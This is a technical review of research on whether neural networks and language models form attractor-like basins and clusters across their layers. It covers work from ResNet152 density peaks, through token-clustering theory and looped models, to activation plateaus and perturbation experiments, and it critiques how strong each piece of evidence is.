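Some work on language models uses the word "energy" for something else. In the 2026 workshop paper *Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics*, Awadhiya samples several chains of reasoning for each maths problem and gives each chain an energy based on its spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a signal is spread over frequencies. Chains with lower energy get more weight in choosing the answer. This raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 84.7% to 90.1%. Awadhiya interprets the gain as evidence that correct reasoning lies in deep, wide basins. But the method scores sampled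 text and doesn't track whether activations settle. A plain majority vote over several samples also often improves accuracy on such problems.

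## How categories form across the layers of classifiers and attention models

Most trained networks pass an input through each layer only once, but because the layers come in a fixed order, researchers can treat depth as time and watch groups form from one layer to the next. More depth strengthened the pull towards single training examples in autoencoders, whereas in image classifiers the groups that form across layers correspond to categories.

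### Density peaks in an image classifier

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues followed 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet classes through the 152-layer classifier ResNet152. In each layer, an image is a point whose coordinates are the activities of that layer's units. They estimated the density of points around each image from the distances to its nearest neighbours. An image is a density peak if it is denser than all its neighbours and is not a neighbour of any denser image. Every other image joins the same peak as the nearest denser image. Peaks that barely rise above the saddle between them count as one.

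This resembles sorting states into basins, with density rising instead of energy falling. But the images don't move within a layer, and the researchers didn't disturb any to see whether they returned. A peak means that the network places many images close together, which could happen without an attractor.

| Layer | Main density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two, roughly light images and dark images |
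| 34 | One |
| 97 to 142 | Two, mostly animals and mostly artifacts |
| 148 | Groups such as insects, birds, ships and buildings |
| Output | Individual classes, with related classes close together |

The network therefore removes a useless distinction before it makes useful ones. At layer 34, a few plain images, such as blobs on an even background, are close to most of the other images. One is a near neighbour of 75,663 of the 90,000 images.

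The peaks at layer 142 only loosely match the division into animals and artifacts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, they score 0.22 against these two categories and about 0 against the 300 classes. The score for the classes rises to 0.55 by the output. Over the same few layers, the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to its own class rises from 10% to 72%. Doimo and colleagues compare this change to nucleation, in which an ordered phase suddenly appears in a liquid.

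Ten other classifiers had the same late rise, but how sudden it is depends partly on the network's design and the measure used. Layer 142 ends one of ResNet152's stages, and the next stage works on a coarser image grid, so the architecture may partly determine where the rise occurs. Measures based on linear correlation change more smoothly because they already reflect the broad groups that form before the classes, whereas a count of nearest neighbours hardly changes until the closest images have the right label. The change was also smoother on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which lack ImageNet's many levels of category.

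Categories form from broad to fine across the layers, as they do in a softmax memory when β rises. Traces of this order remain at the output, where the saddles between similar dog breeds are higher than those between dogs and other animals.

### Recurrent networks that slow down

A recurrent vision network applies the same weights repeatedly, so it has time steps as well as layers. In *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition*, Thorat, Doerig and Kietzmann (2023) trained such networks to sort small photographs into 100 classes at each of 10 steps. The activities changed less with every step, as though the networks were settling into an answer.

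However, the changes were just as large for images the network already classified correctly as for those it still misclassified. Untrained networks also slowed down. Thorat and colleagues consider this unlike attractor dynamics, in which a state should stop moving once it reaches its category.

The result doesn't rule out attractors, because a correct answer requires only that the state is on the right side of a border, which may be far from any resting point. In these networks, each class's region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Images that were misclassified at first and later classified correctly tended to have shorter vectors and to lie near the edge of a cone, where an ordinary step could carry them across. The same amount of movement could therefore correct the classification of one image and leave another in its class. Finding out whether each cone contains an attractor would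 require running the network for longer or disturbing its state.

### Depth and breadth of data

*Absolute abstraction* (Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues, 2024) argues that depth alone does not produce abstract representations. A network trained only on handwritten 2s can use its units to represent slant and position. If it must also represent letters and clothes with the same number of units, it has to give up some of that detail.

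They turned this trade into a mathematical operation that adds a broad new feature, removes the finest one and keeps the total information constant. Repeating it leads from any starting code to one distribution, closely related to what they call the Hierarchical Feature Model:

$$P(s) \propto e^{-g\,m_s}$$

Here s is a list of on-off features ordered from broad to fine, m_s is the position of the finest feature that is on, and g is a constant. With three features, the states 001, 011, 101 and 111 are equally likely, so knowing that the finest feature is on doesn't help predict the broader ones.

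The researchers trained autoencoders and deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time, on datasets that grew from images of the digit 2 to all digits, letters and clothes. The internal codes generally moved closer to the predicted distribution as the networks got deeper and the data got broader. In the belief networks, the codes in a layer at a fixed depth first approached this distribution, then moved away from it as the data broadened further. Much longer training made some codes collapse to one or two states.

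These results support the claim that breadth changes what a deep layer encodes. But the measure depends only on the statistics of the code, not on what its units stand for, so it can't show that the network has formed the categories people use.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

An image classifier processes each image separately, whereas the tokens of a text act on one another through attention. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews a theory that treats them as interacting particles. Each token is a vector of length 1, and so a point on a sphere. Depth becomes continuous time t, and token i moves according to

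$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\left(\sum_j p_{ij}\,x_j\right), \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_k}}$$

The model implements normalisation with the operator P, which removes any motion that would change the vector's length. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, so they leave vectors unchanged.

Attention weights are computed in the same way as the weights in a softmax memory. The memory's stored patterns stay fixed, but in attention each token is both a moving state and a pattern that attracts the others. Tokens move towards the tokens most like them, and the energy landscape changes as they move.

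In a slightly simpler version, without the softmax denominator, the tokens move downhill in

$$E = -\frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}$$

where n is the number of tokens. (Rigollet uses the opposite sign, so that the energy rises.) The energy is lowest when all the tokens coincide. Other resting arrangements exist, but each has some direction of escape, like the ridge at 0 in the double well. In three or more dimensions, the tokens therefore end at a single point for every β and almost every start. The theorem also holds with the denominator.

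### Why groups last and then merge

Although the final state has only one cluster, several can form on the way and last a long time. By one calculation, there are about √β early clusters. Rigollet connects this stage to mean shift, an older algorithm that defines a cluster as the basin of a peak in a smoothed density. In the token model, the density must be recalculated continually as the points move.

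Two tight groups of equal size show why clusters last. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between them, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The model then reduces to

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{2(1-\rho^2)}{1+e^{\beta(1-\rho)}}$$

The table gives the solution for groups that start at right angles.

| β | Attention each group first pays to the other | Time until ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
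| 1 | 27% | 3 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 18 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 12 million |

If a layer corresponds to about one unit of time, the groups would merge within a 100-layer network at β = 5 but barely move at β = 10. In general, tokens gather into groups in a time proportional to β, and the groups can last for a time exponential in β. Mathematicians call these long-lasting but temporary groups metastable, whereas the states that Ramsauer and colleagues call metastable are fixed points.

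With more than two groups, the closest pair merges first. At β = 10, a pair with a similarity of 0.5 moves together about 110 times as fast as a pair at right angles, so the energy stays almost level for long periods and drops suddenly at each merger.

In the early layers, attention therefore turns a diffuse cloud of token vectors into separate groups by removing the differences within each group. In later layers, it removes the differences between groups, until all the token vectors are the same. A network that stops between these two stages has several groups.

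Token clusters merge from fine to broad, the reverse of the order in ResNet152. The classifier is trained to make fine distinctions at its output, whereas the token model has no task. Each token cluster also contains tokens from only one text, and another text forms its own clusters elsewhere, so a token cluster isn't yet a category that many inputs share.

The placement of normalisation affects how quickly the vectors merge. If normalisation follows attention, as in the equation above, the gap 1 − ρ eventually shrinks like e^(−2t). If it comes before attention, as in GPT and Llama models, the vectors grow longer and turn more slowly, so the gap shrinks only like 1/t².

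Long texts merge faster because attention spreads over more tokens. When every pair has similarity ρ, a single attention stage gives all n tokens nearly the same output direction unless β exceeds about

$$\frac{\ln n}{1-\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.5, this is about 14 for a thousand tokens and 28 for a million. Some models built for long texts, including versions of Qwen, make β grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

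### Causal masks, noise and high dimension

Rigollet's model lets every token attend to the whole text. Most language models use a causal mask, so the first token attends only to itself, and the value matrix alone determines where it goes. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that later tokens are drawn to one of two opposite points along the direction that the value matrix stretches most. In the main theorem, once the earlier tokens have settled, the next one comes arbitrarily close to one of these points again and again, except on a single path.

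The proof requires a symmetric value matrix with a positive largest eigenvalue, along with restrictions on the queries and keys. If that eigenvalue is negative, some tokens settle somewhere other than the two end points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that trained transformers are unlikely to meet the conditions exactly. When the conditions hold, the weights determine the same two end points for every text, and a token's final position carries only one bit of information.

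Randomness can also prevent the merger into one cluster. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, gave each layer a new random value matrix, as in a network before training. They prove that two tokens in d dimensions always end at either the same point or opposite points, and that the opposite outcome is possible only if

$$\cosh(2\beta) > d - 2$$

The threshold is β ≈ 0.66 in 4 dimensions and β ≈ 3.7 in 768. In simulations with more tokens, opposite pairs still appeared and lasted. But Fedorov and colleagues saw no long-lived intermediate clusters like those in Rigollet's model, and at high β the tokens reached their end state faster than without noise.

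A 128-layer attention network trained on CIFAR-10 was more accurate when its value matrices started as random matrices than when they all started as the identity. This shows that starting weights affect accuracy, but not that opposite clusters caused the improvement.

In very high dimensions, the clusters can become permanent. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, studied N tokens in N dimensions with the usual scaling of attention scores, which corresponds to β = 1 in their units. The important quantity is the overlap gap Δ, which is 1 minus the highest similarity between two clusters. The lifetime of small clusters grows as

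$$\tau \sim \frac{1}{\gamma N}\,e^{\beta\sqrt{N}\,\Delta}$$

where γ is the size of each update. With β = 1, Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, this gives roughly 29,000 updates for 1,024 tokens and 64 billion for 4,096.

Clusters in any finite system can still merge if the system runs for long enough. If N goes to infinity first, attention between clusters vanishes and the clusters never merge, so they are attractors in the strict sense. These attractors form a continuous family, because a whole cluster can turn to a new direction and stay there.

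Not all of these states can be reached from a random start. At low β, the tokens merge into one cluster. Above a threshold, they form one large cluster and many tiny ones, and at even higher β only tiny ones remain. Very sharp attention (high β) therefore preserves distinctions by splitting the text into groups of a few tokens, which are too small to resemble broad categories.

### Feedforward layers and trained weights

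All these models omit the feedforward layers, and most use a single attention head and simple weights that don't change from layer to layer. A feedforward layer acts on each token independently. It can't separate two identical vectors, but it can enlarge a small difference that attention has left.

Some of the predicted clustering appears in trained models. Rigollet shows that in ALBERT, a relative of BERT, the similarities between tokens move towards 1 over 48 layers. But ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, which makes it unusually close to the theory.

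Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, worked out how more general weights affect the tokens when their lengths are free to change. Let W be the matrix that compares queries with keys, V the value matrix, and

$$A = W\,(V^{\top})^{-1}$$

If A is negative definite and W is positive definite, meaning that xᵀAx is negative and xᵀWx is positive for every nonzero vector x, all the tokens shrink to zero. In simulations with other weights, the tokens usually grew without limit and formed a few groups, each moving in its own direction.

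The researchers also trained a 24-layer language model with its weights constrained to the growing case. Groups of tokens with similar directions persisted in its later layers, even though the model included feedforward layers and normalisation. Models in the shrinking case performed worse, and rotary position codes favoured growth. Trained weights can avoid the collapse to zero and still produce clusters. The researchers did not test whether a token returns to its group after a disturbance. These groups of tokens within a text also differ from the concept clusters that other researchers have reported across prompts in Llama.

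### Language models that repeat a block

Looped language models, also called recurrent-depth models, apply the same block of layers many times before producing each token. Because the block is the same on each pass, researchers can measure directly whether the model's state approaches a fixed point.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models on 256 school maths problems and measured how far the residual stream was from its state after 128 loops. This distance is zero at loop 128 by definition, so the evidence that a model settles is that the distance becomes small early. It fell quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops, but Ouro's state kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer of the block reached its own fixed point, so the state followed the same closed path on every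 loop.

The three models that settled all use input injection, which feeds the original input back into the block on every loop. Ouro does not use it. In tests on untrained networks, injection made most designs stable, and every design without it was unstable.

Blayney and colleagues also measured the linear part of the update, which carries the old state into the next loop. Its largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, was 0.48 in the converted Llama and 0.45 and 0.52 in two similar models. At 0.52, ten loops shrink a carried-over disturbance to about 0.14% of its size. Blayney and colleagues report 0.24 for Huginn, but this analysis doesn't strictly apply to that model because it normalises its residual stream. These measurements also leave out the nonlinear layers, so they are not a full eigenvalue test for an attractor.

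A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the linear part matters. The researchers trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 loops and set this factor themselves. At 0.25, the model's perplexity stayed steady when it ran for more loops than in training, but at 1, the residual stream kept growing and perplexity rose.

The steady perplexity also suggests that collapse with depth is avoidable. If the extra loops had merged all the tokens into one point, the model could not have predicted different words after different contexts. Input injection probably helps prevent this merging, because it restores the differences between tokens on every loop.

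Injection also changes what a fixed point can represent. In a Hopfield network, the input sets the starting state and the landscape stays the same, so many inputs can share a basin. In a looped model with injection, the input is part of the map, so each prompt creates its own landscape. If that landscape has only one attractor, every starting state reaches it, and basins cannot distinguish categories. Two prompts about dogs might have nearby fixed points, but they would not share a basin.

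Training affects whether the fixed points appear. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when training backpropagated errors through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it backpropagated them through only the last two.

They also tested whether a looped model can rely on only the final state of earlier tokens. Such a model normally stores separate keys and values for these tokens at each loop, but if the tokens have settled, the last set should be enough. In a model with 1.6 billion weights trained at a fixed number of loops, keeping only the last set cut accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 50.6% to 21.2%. Models trained with varying numbers of loops, using a schedule that adapted during training, stayed within 0.4 points of their usual average benchmark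 score.

Tokens settle at different times. Huang and colleagues counted a token in Huginn as settled once the change in its vector fell below 2% per loop and stayed there. Some tokens settled before others that came earlier in the sequence, and the correlation between a token's position and its settling time was only 0.14.

In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) made the fixed point part of the design. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer makes a first guess at the output vector, and a smaller network refines it until it nearly stops changing. The smaller network also receives the first guess at every step, which prevents all inputs from ending at the same point. A version with 770 million weights outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion weights trained on twice as much text. Another version, with 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples,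 solved 91.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles and 93.1% of hard mazes in the test sets.

The refinement may find fixed points that are not attractors, because its equation solver can also reach points that plain repetition would move away from. However, the solver improved quality only marginally over plain repetition, which suggests that the fixed points it found were mostly stable.

During training, the first guess moved closer to the fixed point of the settling process that refined it, until Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove that process with little loss. A single pass through a network can therefore end near a fixed point of a separate settling process, even when that process no longer runs.

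## Stable regions and concept attractors in trained language models

An ordinary language model has no repeated block, so researchers can't watch its state settle as they can in a looped model. Some look for basins by changing the model's activations partway through its computation and checking whether the output changes. Others collect the activations from many prompts on one subject and check whether they cluster in one region.

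### From one prompt to another in 50 steps

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, worked with pairs of prompts. For each prompt they recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token, which gave two vectors, A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt again, swapped A for the mixture A + α(B − A), and let the remaining layers finish. The share α took 50 evenly spaced values from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). They measured the effect as

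$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert$$

where F gives the residual stream after the last layer. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve run from 0 to 1.

One pair consisted of "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the curve stayed near 0, jumped, and then stayed near 1. The model's preference between its two top predictions, "quiet" and "a", jumped in much the same way. Two other pairs with dissimilar endings gave curves of the same shape. Three pairs with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines.

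Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, and other researchers call them activation plateaus. The basin theory predicts this shape. In the double well from the first section, a point that starts 55% of the way from −1 to +1 is 83% of the way after five updates and reaches +1 after nine.

They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books. The median curve had a sharper jump in larger models, both in the Qwen2 family (0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in the open OLMo family (1 and 7 billion). The OLMo curves were almost straight with random starting weights and steepened during training, though the smaller model's curve stopped steepening earlier.

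They also drew flat slices through the activation space, colouring each point by how closely the output matched that of each of three prompts. The colours blended smoothly early in training and later formed solid patches with narrow borders. In a few slices, existing patches appear to split, much as one basin divides into several during autoencoder training.

### Straight lines and shared words

Janiak and colleagues take a straight line as a sign that two similar prompts share a stable region. But untrained models also give straight lines, and nobody thinks they have stable regions. Only the distance before dividing by d(1) can distinguish these cases, because d(1) should be tiny if the prompts share a region but need not be if there are no regions.

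A related weakness in the evidence that regions follow meaning is that, among the book passages, pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 (a straight line has slope 1) consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different ones. One of the nearly straight pairs consists of "The sale of big furniture barely paid the" and a passage about a character striking up a tune, which share little except the final "the".

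After one layer, the vector at the last token still depends heavily on that token, so two passages that both end in "the" have similar vectors there. The experiment also leaves the rest of the first passage unchanged, even at α = 1. It makes a small change to one vector, and almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. The "mist" and "dust" pair may look straight for the same reason.

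In the larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar prompt pairs differed less. Janiak and colleagues suggest that better models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, the regions of a strong model may be too narrow to serve as everyday categories.

### Which layers make the jump

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, repeated the experiment in GPT-2 Large, an older model with 36 layers, and recorded the stream at every later layer instead of only at the end. With each layer, the flat parts became flatter and the jump sharper. How flat and sharp they became depended mostly on the number of layers between the change and the measurement, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

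They then froze one type of stage at a time by replacing its output with the average over all the mixtures. Freezing attention had little effect, but freezing the feedforward stages removed the plateaus completely. This counts against explaining plateaus by the match between attention and softmax memory. A version of the model without the usual normalisation gave almost the same curves.

The sensitivity of the feedforward stages, measured by the size of their Jacobians, peaked at the jump. Mixtures on either side moved towards the nearer of the two prompts, so in deeper layers few remained near the border.

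Janiak and colleagues reported similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but said, without showing the data, that Google's open Gemma models were an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models, so the exception does not cover the whole Gemma family, though the two experiments disturbed the activations differently. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the replications are not fully independent.

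Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also measured the shape of the regions. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, until the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. Some directions came from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For two directions, let x and y be the push along each, as a fraction of the push that crosses the threshold alone. The border then follows

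$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

With p = 2 the border is a circle, and with a larger p it bulges outwards between the two directions. The mean p was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.03 for random ones. At 2.42, the border is about 6% farther away for an even mixture of two concepts than for either concept alone. This small bulge appeared in all six models and disappeared as the researchers turned the directions away from the concepts.

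They interpret the plateaus as a sign of error correction, in which the model suppresses noise but still responds to meaningful changes. They acknowledge that the plateaus might instead reflect broad basins of attraction or a tendency to return to the surface where normal activations lie.

### A flat output and a converging state

Nonaka (2026), in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, defines the plateau around an activation as the connected set of inputs whose outputs stay within a chosen distance of that activation's output. Every continuous network has plateaus in this sense. Even the map f(x) = 2x, which doubles all differences, has them, because inputs within 0.05 of a give outputs within 0.1 of f(a).

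A basin requires more than a stable region does, because the states inside it must converge. Janiak and colleagues measured only the end of the model, so their curves can't show how the differences between states changed in earlier layers. The differences might shrink steadily, or they might survive almost to the end until a late layer discards them.

Recording every layer, as Shinkle and Heimersheim did, gets closer to an answer, but their measure is also relative. For a state x between the two reference states A and B, it is

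$$\frac{\lVert x - A \rVert}{\lVert x - A \rVert + \lVert x - B \rVert}$$

Suppose that each layer doubles the distance between A and B but multiplies small differences near A by only 1.6. After ten layers, a small difference near A has grown 110-fold and the distance between A and B has grown 1,024-fold. The measure, which is the ratio of the two, has fallen to about a tenth of its starting value. The curve near A therefore looks flat, even though every state has moved away from its neighbours rather than converging with them.

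A defender of the basin theory could reasonably reply that the angle between two states is a fairer measure than the distance. The residual stream grows from layer to layer, and each stage of a typical model reads a copy rescaled to a standard length. If the stream grows faster than the difference between two states, the rescaled copies still become more alike. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested cosine distance, which depends on this angle, but they used it to measure the shape of the border. They do not report whether a rotation of, say, 10 degrees at an early layer had shrunk by the end of the model.

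### Prompts that gather at one layer

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds: The Lord of the Rings, Narnia, Star Wars and Harry Potter. Prompts about the same world shared almost no keywords, yet their activations at layer 24 formed a separate cluster for each world.

Other subjects clustered at other layers, such as programming languages at layer 19, literature at layer 18 and natural languages at layer 27. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B, showed similar clusters at different layers.

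*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. Representations of prompts on related subjects moved closer together from about the middle layer onwards. This effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the category labels, so the clustering reflects the subjects. It also seems to be a general property of these models.

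Chytas and Singh explain the clusters with iterated function systems. An iterated function system is a finite set of contractions, which are maps that bring all points closer together. Applying these maps repeatedly moves any starting set towards the same final set, called the system's attractor. On this view, the layers up to the clustering depth act like repeated contractions that pull every prompt about Narnia towards a Narnia attractor.

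To support this, they fitted a map to each concept,

$$\varphi(v) = Mv + t$$

and applied it repeatedly to the vectors at layer 0, so that they landed near the model's own vectors at the clustering layer. They required the matrix M to shrink distances. The fitted map therefore had an attractor before they looked at any data, and its existence is not a finding about the model.

A good fit is also easy to obtain, because a matrix for Llama's stream has nearly 17 million entries and seven prompts provide fewer than 29,000 numbers to match. Even M = 0 fits a tight cluster well if t is the cluster's centre. The map then sends every vector to the centre in one step, and the only error is the spread of the cluster.

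Fitting each concept separately avoids the hardest part of the problem, because the model processes prompts about Narnia and Python through the same layers and receives no label indicating which map applies. A single map with a separate attractor for each concept would also have to stretch the space between the attractors, as the autoencoders did. A proper test would fit one set of maps to all the concepts together and then predict where new prompts end up.

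For the applications, Chytas and Singh use an even simpler "attractor", the average of the activations from a concept's prompts at one layer. Any set of vectors has an average. When the model's output stage converts these averages into words, the one for Harry Potter gives "wizard" and "Hogwarts", and the one for The Lord of the Rings gives "Tolkien" and "Auckland". The words show that the average carries information about the subject, but a cluster centre would carry that information whether or not it attracted anything.

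They choose the layer that maximises the distance between cluster centres minus the spread within clusters, so no later layer separates the groups better by this measure. A state that joins its group's cluster at layer 24 of 32 may leave it in the remaining eight layers, in which case states would pass through the cluster rather than settle in it.

Some clusters also follow the source of the data. When Chytas and Singh combined two collections of English sentences written in different styles, the sentences formed two clusters. They interpret these as two attractors within one concept, but sorting the sentences by style would produce the same pattern.

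### Blocking an invented author

TOFU tests whether a model can forget some of what it learned. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. After a model is trained on this data, an unlearning method must stop it from answering questions about 1%, 5% or 10% of these authors without harming its other knowledge.

Chytas and Singh averaged the layer-24 activations for each author they wanted to remove. When a new activation was too similar to a stored average, they replaced the model's answer with a fixed refusal. The table compares this with two other methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to get the unwanted answers wrong, and ECO uses a trained classifier to recognise the unwanted questions and adds noise to them. Rouge recall measures how much of the correct answer still appears, so lower is better. Utility measures the remaining knowledge, so higher is better.

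| Method | 2 authors: Rouge / utility | 10 authors: Rouge / utility | 20 authors: Rouge / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.67 / 62.67 | 97.67 / 62.67 | 97.67 / 62.67 |
| Gradient ascent | 43.61 / 60.24 | 0.09 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| ECO | 3.32 / 62.57 | 7.62 / 62.57 | 6.94 / 62.35 |
| Similarity to the average | 0.48 / 62.67 | 10.33 / 61.20 | 19.54 / 61.34 |

The averaging method needs no training and no examples of what to keep. It works almost perfectly with two authors, but with 20 authors about a fifth of the answers still seem to get through (a score of 19.54), and ECO does better on both measures. The method changes the model's reply but not its weights, so the model hasn't forgotten anything.

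The test adds little evidence for attractors beyond the clusters themselves, because a similarity threshold works whenever the groups are far enough apart, whatever caused the separation. Chytas and Singh also describe computing the averages from all of an author's questions, so the test doesn't show how well the averages identify new questions.

Their steering experiments come closer to a test, because they change the activations. They subtracted an average activation for toxic text from every token's activation at layer 16 of a Llama 2 model that was rewriting rude comments. This cut a toxicity score from 71.60 to 37.66, but also made the output less similar to the reference text. If the concept is a basin, small pushes should have little effect and large ones should cause a sudden change, whereas the effect of pushing along a feature direction should grow more gradually. A single push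 size can't distinguish between the two, but a series of sizes could, much like the 50 mixtures Janiak and colleagues used.

### Pushing the stream off course

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested directly whether a disturbed state returns. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B twice per layer on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and found the two directions along which it varied most. In the plane defined by these directions, the passages followed similar curved paths through the layers. While the model processed the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that," they moved its state to points on a grid in the plane and followed it through the next 12 half-layers.

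The state recovered fairly well after being moved at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended far from its normal path after being moved at layer 0 or 31. Layer 31 is the last of the 32 layers, so there was almost no time to recover. In the conference version of *Transformer Dynamics*, by contrast, states return after moves at layers 0 and 7, but after moves at later layers they drift in a consistent direction without returning to where they were. The conference version calls this result preliminary, and the longer paper describes only a "pseudo-attractor".

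Even a clear recovery would not show that categories have basins. The plane has only two dimensions while the residual stream has 4,096, so two states can coincide on the plane but be far apart in the full space. All the passages also follow nearly the same path on the plane, so a return to that path would be evidence for one wide channel shared by the texts rather than a separate basin for each subject. The moved states were also unnatural, because two of their coordinates came from the grid and the rest from the average activation.

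In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) worked with the whole residual stream, adding a vector for a concept, such as "origami" or "betrayal", to the activations of the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams returned towards 1, and the component of their difference along the added vector shrank exponentially.

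This is the best evidence so far that a language model undoes a disturbance, but each measurement has another possible explanation. Two streams become more similar in direction whenever later layers add the same large vectors to both. If a stream of length 10 grows to length 100 while a difference of length 5 at right angles to it stays the same, the similarity rises from 0.89 to 0.999. The part of the difference along the disturbance vector can also shrink because the difference has rotated toward other directions rather than shrunk overall.

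When prompted to identify which of ten sentences contained an injected thought, the model chose correctly in up to 88% of trials with injection at layer 2. It could not have done this without retaining information about the injection. Hahami and colleagues found that attention heads at other positions picked up the signal and passed it to the final token. The effect of the injection therefore persists elsewhere in the model, even if the residual stream at the disturbed tokens partly recovers.

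*Chaos in reason* (2026) measured the size of a disturbance directly, starting from small changes around a single token. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. This need not contradict Hahami and colleagues, since a disturbance can grow in absolute size while shrinking relative to a growing residual stream. The result does rule out steady contraction from the first layer to the last in the model tested.

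### How layers combine

The eigenvalue test from the first section applies to one map that repeats. With a different map at every layer, it can fail badly. Take two layers with the Jacobians

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so running either layer repeatedly would eventually shrink any small disturbance. But running one layer after the other stretches some disturbances about 4.5-fold. Testing whether a transformer contracts therefore requires examining the combined effect of its layers.

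*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) analyzes the eigenvalues of each layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Every layer had some eigenvalues above 1 in absolute value, so no layer was a pure contraction. In Llama's middle layers, 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues exceeded this threshold. But the product of all of Llama's layers had an effective rank of only 6.7. Effective rank is an estimate of how many independent directions, out of 4,096 here, carry most of the effect. In OLMo, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, which means that the model learned this compression.

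They conclude that only about seven directions survive from the start of Llama to the end. But effective rank is another relative measure. A map that stretched seven directions a thousandfold and left the rest unchanged would also have an effective rank of about 7, even though it would shrink no disturbance. The learned structure that produces the funnel also increased the overall size of the combined map by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that the map strongly amplifies a few directions. The calculation also gave each layer a single token with no context, so it leaves out everything that passes between tokens.

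### The measurement that would decide

*Hallucination Basins* (2026) points out that if every layer brought all states closer together, the outputs would collapse and the information would disappear. It therefore defines a basin locally, as a region around a reference state in which each layer of some block shrinks the distance to that reference by at least a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.9, ten layers would reduce the distance to at most about 35% of its starting value. This definition suits a transformer because it doesn't require applying the same map forever, and researchers can check whether a given region meets it.

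To test whether a category has a stable region or attractor, researchers could collect many prompts about dogs and cats that end in the same words, and choose which layers to study before looking at the results. They would disturb each state in many directions and by different amounts, including towards the states of other real prompts, then follow the disturbed and undisturbed states through every later layer. They would measure both the distance and the angle between the two at all token positions, not only the disturbed one.

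If "dog" is a basin, disturbances that stay inside it should shrink, but the distance between dog and cat states should not. Larger disturbances should move the state into the "cat" basin. The same pattern should appear with new prompts but not in an untrained model. If all the distances shrink together, the model is only adding the same vectors to every state.

An intermediate outcome is that the states might return to a surface shared by all prompts about dogs but keep their positions on it, like points on the ring in the diffusion experiments. Disturbances along the surface would then last, and only those that left it would die out. Nonaka's thesis proposal includes a simple version of the experiment, which follows points inside and outside a plateau from layer to layer to see whether anything attracts them.

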